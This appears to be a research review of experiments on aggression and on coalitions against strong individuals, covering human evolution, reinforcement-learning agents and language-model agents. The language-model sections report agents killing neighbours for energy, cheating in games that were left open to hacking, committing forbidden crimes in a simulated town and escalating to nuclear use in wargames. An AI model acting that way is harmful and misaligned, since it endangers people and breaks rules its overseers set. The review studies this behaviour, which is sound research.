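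Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, also explains why such killings carry little risk for the attackers. Lanchester's square law illustrates the danger they must overcome. If one man is nine times as effective in a fight as each of the others, he is an even match for three of them. Four attackers would win, but each would run a 34 percent risk of dying. With eight, the risk is still about 7 percent each, and nobody wants to start the fight without being sure that the other seven will join in. If the eight can talk beforehand, they can confirm that all of them will take part and choose a moment when the man is asleep or unarmed. This gives them a local imbalance of power in their favour, and their risk may then be close to zero, however strong he is.

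According to Wrangham, hunter-gatherers most often delegate the killing to one man, typically a relative of the victim, who carries out an ambush. Choosing a relative may lower the risk of a feud. In other cases the group attacks together, or approves of a killing for which one man takes responsibility. Without the group's agreement, people may see the killer as a danger and kill him too.

Chimpanzees don't seem able to single out a bully and gang up on him. Boehm thought they could, based on 13 severe gang attacks by chimpanzees on adult males of their own community, seven of them fatal. Wrangham re-examined these attacks and disagreed. Dominant males were attackers about twice as often as they were victims. Observers saw five of the attacks from the beginning, and in four of these the victim had come to the attackers, which suggests they hadn't gone looking for him. Attackers were injured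 in three cases. The gangs were also smaller than those that kill neighbours. At least six males took part in nine out of ten lethal attacks on adult males from other communities, but two of the seven lethal attacks within communities involved only two males.

The death of Pimu, the dominant male of a community at Mahale in Tanzania, shows the difference. Pimu bit a rival while the two were grooming, and they fought. Four other males then attacked the wounded Pimu on and off for more than two hours. The coalition removed a strong individual, but its leader, Alofu, became the new dominant male.

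Wrangham's explanation is that raiders can treat any outsider as a target, so they don't need to discuss whom to attack. Within a community, males would first have to agree on a victim and on who was siding with whom, which probably requires language.

The biggest weakness of this account is that nobody knows how often early humans executed one another. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham's admission that past rates are impossible to quantify. He therefore relies on indirect evidence. From about 300,000 years ago, human fossils show shorter faces, smaller molars and lighter bodies. Domesticated animals changed in similar ways, so these features may reflect selection against hot-tempered aggression. But executions are only one possible cause. Women may have preferred less aggressive men, larger brains may have brought more self-control, or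 groups may have shunned bullies instead of killing them. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown that shunning works without the threat of death, and that killing can be safer than a milder punishment because the victim can't fight back later. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show which process mattered most.

Wrangham also acknowledges that researchers have not modelled exactly when subordinates gain from killing a dominant individual, who may contribute a lot to the group. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* points to archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, among foragers on the Pacific Northwest coast of North America, so coalitions evidently did not prevent the strong from dominating in every society.

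The narrower claim, that planning makes it low-risk to kill a strong individual, rests on descriptions of recent societies, not on what happened 300,000 years ago. These descriptions probably make plots look safer than they are, because successful executions are more likely to be recorded than plots that the target discovered in time.

### What makes retaliation a deterrent

An attack that does the attacker little immediate harm can still be a bad idea. In the opening section's example, a much stronger agent expects a payoff of 85 from attacking, after losing 5 in the fight, and 50 from peace. If later retaliation by others would reduce its payoff by another 100, its expected payoff from attacking is 85 − 100*q*, where *q* is the chance that they retaliate. Attacking is then worse than peace when *q* exceeds 35 percent. The threat of retaliation can deter the attack even if the victim wouldn't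 survive, as long as someone else is able to retaliate.

Retaliation requires somebody who remembers the attack, knows who carried it out, and is willing and able to act. If each of these three conditions independently has an 80 percent chance of being met, *q* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, and the attack isn't worthwhile. At 70 percent each, *q* is 34 percent and the attack is barely worthwhile. Moderate weaknesses in all three can therefore remove the deterrent even if no single one would. The attacker must also expect the retaliation and care about it. If it gives later losses only half the weight of present ones, *q* has to exceed 70 percent to deter it.

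Getting bystanders to join is often the hardest part of forming a coalition against a strong attacker. Suppose three bystanders would each gain 20 if an aggressor were gone, but removing it would mean losses of 30 in total. None of them will act alone, since that would mean losing 30 to gain 20. If they share the losses equally, each loses 10 and comes out ahead, but each would do better still by leaving the job to the other two. Bystanders may also side with the stronger party. Among chimpanzees, males who join a gang attack tend to support whoever is winning, which reduces what a strong aggressor stands to lose by attacking.

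*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* mathematically models how individuals come to support one another in conflicts. It links large coalitions to better memory of past events, greater awareness of ongoing conflicts and more skill in attracting allies. Apes sometimes form coalitions that limit a dominant individual, but these are usually small and short-lived.

Software agents could meet some of these conditions more easily than people. A shared log can preserve a record of an attack indefinitely. But a log helps only if it identifies the attacker, and an agent that can act through a new account or an identical copy may be hard to identify. Records can also be hard to use. In the CoopEval experiments, language models earned less when they could see the records of a partner's earlier partners as well as the partner's own, even though the extra information should in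 principle help an agent tell an unprovoked betrayal from a justified punishment.

Even reliable retaliation doesn't guarantee peace. Waorani raiders had every reason to expect revenge, and they raided anyway.

### A coalition of language-model agents

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a prehistoric society in which language-model agents could form coalitions and kill each other. Each run began with eight GPT-5-mini agents and lasted up to 80 steps. The agents could gather plants, hunt, have offspring, share health points and send messages. They could also rob others of health points or fight them; fighting did damage but gave the attacker no health. A failed attack did not trigger an automatic counter-attack, so agents chose whether to retaliate. All agents had the same physical ability, and the simulation's formula gives an attack on an equal a 60 percent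 chance of success.

The researchers gave the agents four moral outlooks, with two agents holding each. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents cared about their families. Reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others, and universal agents cared about everyone. In most runs, every agent could see the others' outlooks.

In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent used its first turn to tell others that the two selfish agents were threats and that the group should build up its health and then eliminate them. On step 2, one selfish agent attacked the other without provocation and cut its health from 20 to 14. The attacker wrote that the other agent would compete with it for the chance to reproduce, and called it "same type, most dangerous". The victim never hit back and used its turns to try to arrange joint hunts with agents that ignored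 it. On step 10, a kin-focused agent that had been neutral at first killed the weakened victim. On step 15, the same agent and the reciprocal agent killed the original attacker. Neither selfish agent reproduced.

The coalition acted pre-emptively, on the basis of visible labels, rather than to punish an aggressor. The reciprocal agent proposed the killings before anyone had attacked, and the first agent to die was the victim of the earlier attacks. All the agents had equal ability, so the coalition did not form against a stronger one. The run better supports Wrangham's point about planning, because agents that could talk chose their targets in advance and created a local imbalance of power where there had been no capability asymmetry.

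The researchers' instructions also influenced what happened. The researchers told the agents which outlook to follow, and the agents' form for hunting notes included a place to plan retaliation by robbing or fighting. The selfish agents weren't told to attack each other, so the attack on step 2 is the more surprising behaviour. But agents rarely killed each other, and a detailed account of one run can't show how often to expect it.

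In four other runs, Zhou and colleagues hid the labels. Selfish agents then lived long enough to reproduce, and the researchers estimate that the selfish line lasted about 30 steps longer. But the other agents gradually learned from memory which agents robbed the weak and never shared. They left the selfish agents' descendants out of joint hunts, and the descendants starved. Exclusion thus killed them without the risk of a fight. Hiding the labels may not explain the whole delay, because these runs also had more food than the run in which the coalition killed both selfish agents.

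Selfish agents or their descendants survived to the end in four of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for universal agents, which seldom started fights. Joining the killers didn't ensure lasting success, since the kin-focused type, which struck the first fatal blow in the run described above, died out in all four runs with scarce food.

Coalitions also depended on how much the agents could communicate. When the researchers allowed one round of messages per step instead of two, four agents tried to hunt the same animal without confirming a plan, and none got the food. After that, only partnerships of two lasted. Two agents were enough to kill a weakened agent of equal ability, but killing a much stronger agent might require a coalition too large to organise with so few messages.

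A smaller experiment in the same paper did vary strength. The researchers created 12 kinds of agent by combining the four outlooks with three levels of physical ability, and tested each of the 144 pairings ten times to see whether one agent would invite the other to cooperate. Weak agents generally preferred strong partners. This suggests that weak agents may join the strong at least as readily as they combine against them, although the experiment tested invitations to cooperate, not choices of sides in a fight. Selfish agents sometimes preferred weaker partners, and their stated reason was a plan to monopolise the resources later.

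## When reinforcement learning agents learn to attack

The language-model agents in that simulated society had learned about enemies and alliances from human writing before their first turn. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without that knowledge and learns to attack only if attacking brings more reward. Experiments with these agents could therefore show whether strength alone leads to aggression, but most have varied something other than the difference in strength between agents that meet.

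### How an agent learns to attack

In the Gathering game described in the opening section, agents learn by a method called Q-learning. *Q*(*o*, *a*) is an agent's estimate of the future reward it will get by taking action *a* when it observes *o*. After each step, the agent moves this estimate a little towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*o*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *o*′ is what it observes next, and "max" selects the best action available then. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an apple now if γ is 0.99, but only 0.07 if γ is 0.9.

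At the start of training, agents choose among eight actions at random, so they fire the beam about once in eight steps. Some shots remove the rival, and the shooter then collects more apples. These apples raise the estimated value of the steps just before them and, after many repetitions, the estimated value of firing. The agent then fires more often in similar situations, even without any built-in hostility.

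Suppose that firing costs an agent one apple, because it has to stop and aim, and that removing a rival for 25 steps brings it an extra 0.1 apples per step. Firing is then worth

0.1 × (γ + γ² + … + γ²⁵),

which is 2.2 apples if γ is 0.99 and 0.84 if γ is 0.9. A patient agent should fire and an impatient one should not, although they are equally strong. Leibo and colleagues did find that agents that gave more weight to the future fired more. The difference disappeared when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, since removing a rival then brought no benefit.

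### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit kept the victim out of the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. These differences usually appeared early in training and persisted.

The researchers then matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones and recorded their rewards. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An agent got more reward by removing a peaceful rival than by sharing the apples with it. Against an aggressive rival, firing back also brought more reward than staying peaceful, because two aggressive agents removed each other in turn and each had some time alone with the apples.

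In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey. When one touches the prey, each hunter within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. Here the uncooperative policy is to hunt alone. The table shows how three properties of the agents affected behaviour in the two games.

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
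| More stored experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because different behaviours are hard to learn in each. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track and aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is a more complex policy than hunting alone. In both games, larger networks made the more complex behaviour more common.

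Even within Gathering, two changes that might both count as greater capability had opposite effects. Agents with larger networks fired the beam more often, while agents with more stored experience fired it less. Leibo and colleagues explain that extra experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. So it is hard to predict whether agents will attack more if we know only that they are more capable.

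Leibo and colleagues tested the effects of capability and scarcity, but not of capability asymmetry. They describe no condition in which agents of unequal ability met. When they matched aggressive policies with peaceful ones, the agents had learned different habits but could fire the same beam. Two agents with large networks may fire at each other more than two with small networks do, but we can't infer from this how a large-network agent would treat a small-network one.

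### One armed agent among twelve

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, extended this kind of game to larger groups. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, but if agents strip an area bare, no apples grow there until the game restarts. A hit with the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

At first apples were plentiful, and the agents learned not to fire because firing gained them nothing. They also became better at harvesting. After about 900 games, they were stripping the map so fast that their harvest eventually fell to less than half of what they had collected when acting at random. From about the 1,500th game, they learned that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves. They gradually began firing even when apples were more plentiful.

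Attacks therefore became common after all the agents had become more capable, even though none had become stronger than the others. Their greater skill made apples scarce, which made attacking worthwhile. The attacks also let the apples recover, because agents that were out of the game weren't eating. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used up the apples sooner.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it harvested apples without exhausting them. It earned more reward than the unarmed agents, which mostly stripped the rest of the map. This clear case of capability asymmetry shows that an agent can learn to use a weapon the others lack simply because doing so increases its reward.

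These results don't show that being the only armed agent makes attacks more likely. Agents also learned to fire when all of them were armed, and late in training a policy that used the beam earned more than one that didn't, however many others used it. For the lone armed agent, the results cover only its earnings and the area it moved through, so we can't tell whether it fired more often per meeting than an agent whose rivals could fire back.

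Perolat and colleagues also mixed fast agents with slow ones, and agents that had large networks with agents that had much smaller ones. A test of asymmetry needs mixes like these, but the researchers compared how much each type earned, not how often it attacked.

The layout of the map could also make equally armed agents unequal. Where walls enclosed parts of the map and left one entrance to each, these areas were easy to defend, and the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. On a map where one enclosed area was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

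### Unequal roles among equal agents

Agents with identical abilities can also settle into a ranking. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents that repeatedly met in random pairs. Each agent saw only which opponent it faced and chose "hawk" or "dove". A hawk facing a dove gained 5 points and the dove lost 2. Two doves got nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each.

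If an opponent plays hawk with probability *h*, playing hawk earns 5(1 − *h*) − 10*h* = 5 − 15*h* on average, and playing dove earns −2*h*. Hawk is better only if *h* is below 5/13, or about 38 percent. If one agent by chance plays hawk more often than that early in training, its opponent does better by playing dove. This makes hawk more profitable for the first agent, and the difference grows until one agent consistently plays hawk and the other dove.

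Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups, which formed 248 different hierarchies. We would expect about 250 if ranks were assigned by chance, so no agent seems to have had a lasting advantage from one group to the next. Yet 231 of the 248 hierarchies formed a straight ranking from top to bottom, compared with only about 2 percent expected if a separate coin toss had settled each of the 15 relationships in a group. This may be because each agent uses a single network for all its opponents, so success against one could make it bolder towards others.

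The ranking depended on agents recognising each other, and dominance relationships weakened when the researchers made information about opponents' identities less reliable. Agents also enforced the ranking without intending to punish anyone. A low-ranked agent that played hawk against a superior usually met another hawk and lost 10 points instead of 2, so it learned to yield again.

Agents that had never belonged to the original group could also pick up the habit. When two experienced agents joined four untrained ones, typically about 80 percent of the relationships among the untrained agents came to match the old hierarchy, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

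Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, found a similar division of roles between two agents of the same design. The agents had to cross a grid, with a large penalty for colliding and a small one for each step before reaching the far side. One agent learned to go straight across, while the other learned to wait or step aside. Whichever agent happened to reach its goal first in training took the straight path from then on.

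The first agent, whose strategy Reddi and Vinnicombe call aggressive, had no way to attack. It just didn't give way, and the other agent lost only a little time. As this report uses the terms, there was neither aggression nor capability asymmetry. The two studies are still a reason for caution when observing AI agents in the field. If one agent always takes what it wants and another always yields, the first may be no stronger, and both may just be following a habit that began by accident.

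### When fighting ability differs

Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, modelled animal groups using reinforcement learning agents with different fighting abilities. Eight individuals met in pairs and chose to be aggressive or submissive. Each got a noisy impression of its opponent's relative strength, and about half of the variation in these impressions reflected real differences.

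If both were aggressive, they fought a round, and each suffered damage of

*e*^(opponent's ability − own ability).

When two animals differed in ability by 1, a large gap in this model, the weaker one suffered 2.72 units of damage per round, about seven times the stronger one's 0.37. Damage also reduced later fighting ability and increased the risk of death.

Individuals with greater fighting ability tended to reach higher ranks, unlike in Rachum's groups, where ability was equal and rank was arbitrary. Most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, and most fighting took place early in the season. Low- or middle-ranked individuals suffered the most total damage. For those in the middle, this may be partly because they had close rivals both above and below them.

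These results resemble those of the assessment models described earlier, in which the weaker side learns to give way. But Leimar and Bshary's agents inherited a trait that determined how rewarding they found aggression, and this trait evolved over thousands of generations along with the speed of learning. The model is therefore better evidence about how unequal animals establish ranks than about whether software without such a trait would start attacking.

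More recently, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained ten agents in Harvest, another game in which apples grow back only if agents leave some uncollected. In one version, five agents had a beam weapon with a wider reach than the other five had. In another, all had the same beam, but five got 0.5 points per apple and five got 1.5.

When agents learned only from their own points, those with the wider beam removed others more effectively. But this measure combines how often an agent fires with how many rivals each shot hits. Suppose both types fire ten times, and a wide beam removes an average of 1.5 rivals per shot while a standard beam removes one. The agents with the wide beam remove 15 rivals and the others ten, even though both are equally inclined to attack. To test whether the wider beam affects aggression, we would need the number of shots per opportunity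 to fire.

In the version with unequal rewards, agents that earned less per apple attacked more. This result is more surprising, because halving the value of every apple should not change an agent's best policy. It halves the gain from removing a rival, but also what the agent gives up while aiming and what it would earn in peace. The difference may therefore come from how the learning method handles small rewards. It probably isn't evidence that poorer agents have more to gain from violence.

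An appendix to *Fairness over Equality* compares agents that were free to fire and overharvest with agents that could do neither. In both unequal versions of Harvest, every type of agent earned more when it was free to do both, so even agents with weaker weapons had an incentive to behave selfishly.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups (2026)* varied the physical strength of two agents joined by a tendon. Each tried to maximise its "empowerment", roughly how much its actions can influence what happens to it later. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to reach an upright position and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. Agents of comparable strength could reach the upright position together.

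The stronger agent was not instructed to restrain its partner, but did so while increasing its own control, so a large gap in strength can harm a weaker agent even when harm isn't the goal. Whether this is aggression is debatable, since almost any strong movement affected the other agent through the tendon. When one agent instead tried to increase the *other's* empowerment, with the same gap in strength, a weaker partner could reach states it couldn't reach before.

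### Making everyone's attacks weaker

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) varied attack strength and measured how often agents attacked. Their agents evolve rather than learning from rewards, and one world sometimes holds more than 60,000 of them. Agents that gather enough food and water produce copies of themselves with small random changes, so behaviour that helps them survive and reproduce becomes more common. Death is permanent, and an attacker can eat what its victim leaves behind.

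A full-strength attack does 10 points of damage, enough to kill any agent. When the researchers reduced the damage to 5 points, agents attacked much less often and killed less often when they did attack. Reducing it to 2.5 points made little further difference. Attacks that rarely kill bring less food, so natural selection favours them less.

This result supports the idea that agents attack more when attacks work better. But every agent's attack became weaker at the same time, so no agent gained an advantage. Bejjani and colleagues varied the effectiveness of attacks, which is closer to the offense-defense balance than to capability asymmetry.

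They also lowered the starting health of newborns from 5 points to 1 and slowed healing. Agents then attacked less often, and the number of kills per attack did not change significantly. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that attacks fell because agents born with low health have to spend more of their early lives looking for food. A full-strength attack kills even the healthiest agent, so the change did not make newborns any easier to kill, and the result does not show whether more vulnerable victims attract more attacks.

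Vision, by contrast, made attacks less frequent but more deadly. In one set of runs, blind agents attacked with about 3.2 percent of their actions and averaged 0.31 kills per attack. Agents that could see a nine-by-nine area around them attacked with only 1.5 percent of their actions but averaged 0.73 kills per attack. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one kill per 100 actions for both groups, so fewer attacks don't always mean that victims are safer.

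### How these experiments can mislead

Small changes in reward can change whom agents attack. In some of their tests in Harvest, Demir and colleagues penalized agents whose earnings differed from the rest of the group's. They meant to encourage fairness, but agents could also narrow the gap by removing a richer agent from the game. Low-reward and high-reward agents fired successfully about equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the others were targeting them. The difference in time out of the game disappeared under a revised method that, among other changes, judged each agent's earnings against its own possible range. A researcher who saw only the attacks might have blamed the inequality, but the penalty had made it worthwhile to attack richer agents.

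*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior (2026)* changed rewards in a similar game so that agents cared about particular neighbours. Agents in closely connected alliances typically reduced their firing fastest early in training. One agent in an alliance later fired more, to its own detriment, which the paper interprets as punishment for the good of its group. The weapon was the same throughout, so differences in ability can't explain these changes in firing.

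In other games, attacking is the assigned task. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining (2026)* trains agents to play tag. Without a technique that keeps the two roles more evenly matched, the pursuer improves much faster than the evader and wins consistently after several hundred rounds. Captures and the capability gap then increase together, but the pursuer chases the evader from the start because the game requires it. The result measures *p*, the chance of success, not whether a stronger agent would choose to chase if it had something else to do.

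Agents also tend to train against others much like themselves. An agent that has met only equals may have no useful estimate of what will happen when it attacks a much weaker or stronger opponent. Behaviour it learned in one group may also work badly against agents from another. If we paired the top-ranked agents from two of Rachum's groups, each might play hawk and expect the other to yield. Both would lose 10 points per meeting until one changed its behaviour, even though no difference in strength had led them to attack.

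In many of these games, victims return to play after a delay. In the earlier example, removing a rival for 25 steps was worth 2.2 apples to a patient agent, while removing it permanently would be worth about 9.9. Temporary removal therefore makes each attack less valuable, but it also gives the attacker a reason to attack again. It also allows victims to fire back when they return.

Perhaps the most important limitation is that attacking carries little risk. In Gathering, firing takes time but can't injure the shooter, so an agent that fires at an equal is in no more physical danger than one that fires at a weaker one, apart from the chance that its target shoots first. Wrangham's hypothesis depends on the danger to attackers falling as their advantage grows, but there is hardly any danger to reduce in a game where attacks are already safe. Such a game could show no effect of unequal strength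 even if the effect would be large where attackers can be hurt.

Leimar and Bshary's model comes closest of those described here to including this risk, because both fighters suffer damage and the weaker suffers more. A direct test with software agents could assign each agent a random strength at the start of every game, let both sides see the difference, and penalize attackers when their attacks fail. The agents would also need a worthwhile alternative to fighting. Researchers could then count attacks per meeting at each level of difference in strength, and repeat the experiment with weaker agents able to flee or hand over some of their apples.

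## When language-model agents attack

Researchers can directly test how unequal strength affects aggression in language-model agents by telling one agent that its neighbour is weak or dangerous. Very few studies have done this. Most have varied hunger, deadlines, the number of players or the wording of the instructions, but not the agents' relative fighting strength.

### Two agents without food

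In the grid world from the opening section, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to eat. Standing still uses one unit per step and moving uses two, so neither agent can last much longer than 20 steps. An agent can roughly double its remaining time by killing its neighbour for its energy. The researchers tested eight models with their standard instructions, and again after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

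| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, "game" sentence added | Shared energy, standard instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but their percentages and standard deviations fit six trials per model for each version of the instructions. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard instructions and in one of six with the extra sentence. Even if the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8 percent of the time. The attack rates of zero are also uncertain, because a model that attacks in 30 percent of such situations has a 12 percent chance of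 not attacking in any of six trials.

The two agents were equally capable, so these results are not about capability asymmetry. They concern scarcity and the low risk of striking first. In the opening section's rule, *c* is close to zero because the victim can't fight back once it is gone, and *s* is low because a peaceful agent will soon starve or be attacked by its neighbour. Under these conditions, it is perhaps more surprising that five of the eight models never attacked than that three did.

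The larger simulations in the same paper couldn't test asymmetry either. Up to 60 agents lived together for 1,000 steps and could build up very different amounts of energy, but energy had no effect on fighting strength. In the paper's sample instructions, an agent sees where its neighbours are but not how much energy they have. The researchers could test asymmetry by making an attack's chance of success depend on both agents' energy and showing each agent both figures.

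Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. One attacker reasoned that taking the other agent's energy might be its only way to survive, and apologised before attacking. But another experiment in the paper casts doubt on this explanation for at least one model. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone and warned that the poison would kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked its neighbour in half of the trials, headed into the poison every time. GPT-4o did so in only a third of its trials, which fits the instinct explanation better.

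The paper also reports that only larger models became aggressive, but two of the models it classes as larger, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked in the two-agent trials. So even within this small sample, more capable models were not reliably more aggressive.

### Newer models in a shared town

All eight models are now well behind the frontier, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the two-agent test with 2026 models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models in a different setting. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with a constitution, a town hall and more than 120 tools. They could punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade all three. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

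| Model running the agents | Violence | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Extreme | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Extreme | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 0 of 10 |
| A mixture of all four | Medium | 3 of 10 |

Every agent started with the same resources and every town had the same rules, so the model, rather than initial inequality, explains why some towns were violent and others weren't. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town, but they ran each version several times and found similar overall behaviour.

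The number of survivors is a poor measure of how violent the agents were. The Gemini agents kept committing crimes throughout the 15 days and none of them died, while the GPT-5-mini agents rarely hurt each other and all died. Crime totals can also mislead, because the Grok agents all died within four days and had less time to commit crimes.

The mixed town ran on four models, so its agents probably differed in ability. But the models also differ in training and habits, so a record of who attacked whom would not isolate the effect of ability. Agents running the same model also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves, so a model's behavior in one population may not reliably predict how it will treat agents of another kind.

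### Telling an agent how strong its opponent is

The study that comes closest to directly manipulating an opponent's strength is about cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played a word game, a blind auction and Battleship against copies of themselves. The researchers deliberately left openings for a player to cheat, either by getting information it was not supposed to have or by interfering with its opponent. One player's instructions described its opponent as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge, or gave no description.

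The description of the opponent changed the rate of cheating by less than one standard error for most models. The rate varied much more between models and between games. This is evidence against the idea that current models cheat far more readily when they believe their opponent is weak.

Roth and colleagues could still have missed a moderate effect, because they ran 5 to 15 series of three games for each combination of model, game and description. If a model cheats in 20 percent of series, the standard error with 15 series is about 10 percentage points. The opponent was also a copy of the player, whatever the instructions said, so a player that expected a weak opponent could discover otherwise during the three games.

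The test also left out most of what makes strength matter in a fight. A strong opponent had no obvious way to punish cheating in these games, so describing an opponent as strong or weak should have had little effect on how risky cheating seemed. If anything, a player should have less need to cheat against a weak opponent, because it can expect to win honestly. Roth and colleagues found that models generally cheated more on harder single-player puzzles. The same tendency would lead to more cheating against opponents described as strong, but the study found little sign of that either.

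Most of this cheating also fell short of an attack. In a wider comparison of 12 models, players got forbidden information in an average of 17.5 percent of series but interfered with the opponent in only 3.8 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception and interfered in 31 percent. Even interference did not remove or disable the opponent, so we can't infer from these figures how often the same models would attack.

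### Simulated international crises

Researchers have also asked language models to play national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early example, a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and others. Eight copies of a model represented eight countries over 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a conflict. Each simulation began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated at first, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation.

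*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that violent actions were nonetheless less common than peaceful ones. It also describes a 2025 study in which Xu and others tested 12 later models, including o1 and o3-mini. Some of the models took catastrophic actions without being told to, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem.

The countries in such simulations differ in more than strength. *Managing Escalation* mentions another study in which models acted most aggressively when they played the United States. This might be because the United States is powerful, or because models have read a great deal about how it has behaved. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the military strength of the same country.

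In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, Alpha and Beta. On each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Alpha had more warheads (1,944 to 347), and Beta had more army divisions (140 to 16).

Payne gave each state the same starting forces in every game, so the games can't show whether a larger advantage would have made an attack more likely. The two states' forces were unequal, but neither state was clearly stronger overall, because each led in one kind of force.

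In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The scoring probably discouraged concessions. Territory generally shifted towards whichever side took the more extreme action, and the shift grew with the gap between the two actions. A leader who conceded while its rival attacked would therefore lose more territory than one who held firm.

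Payne describes a "superiority paradox" in games without a deadline, where GPT-5.2 had 57 percent of the two sides' combined nuclear power but lost every time to the other models. The scoring may partly explain this, because it rewarded a side for using its weapons and not for having them. But the models' private reasoning points to another cause. Opponents noticed that GPT-5.2 kept acting less forcefully than it had threatened to, and they escalated because they expected little retaliation despite its larger arsenal.

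The choice of model again mattered greatly. In a scenario where each leader's allies were watching for signs of weakness, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario with the same starting forces for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling.

Payne did vary which side the instructions described as rising. In some games Alpha was the rising challenger and Beta the declining power, and in others it was the other way around. Leaders in both positions argued for acting before the balance shifted, much as Fearon's account of shifting power would predict. But the instructions had supplied much of that argument, telling the rising side that this was its moment to challenge the established order and the declining side that weakness would speed its decline. One model justified attacking by citing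 the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. These games are better evidence that models will adopt a case for preventive war than that they would come up with one themselves.

Deadlines had the clearest effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, whoever hesitated would face annihilation, and in another, defeat would mean the end of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

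### Later work with simpler games

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a game without countries or weapons. Two equal agents repeatedly chose between "attack" and "do nothing", and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes as in the first-strike game described earlier, from attacking a peaceful opponent (best) to being the only one not to attack (worst). GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games under each set of rules, for a total of 320 games.

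| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% |

Evenly matched agents often attacked each other when the rules made a successful first strike the best outcome. When two agents played without messages, nearly all attacks came in the first round, before either agent had provoked the other. Letting agents exchange messages reduced attacks, even though their promises weren't binding.

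The increase with three agents is harder to interpret. If each agent independently attacks with the same probability, a 65 percent chance that at least one of two agents attacks rises to 79 percent with three. Adding a third agent could therefore account for much of the increase without making any agent more aggressive. This calculation is only rough because the models differed a lot in how readily they attacked.

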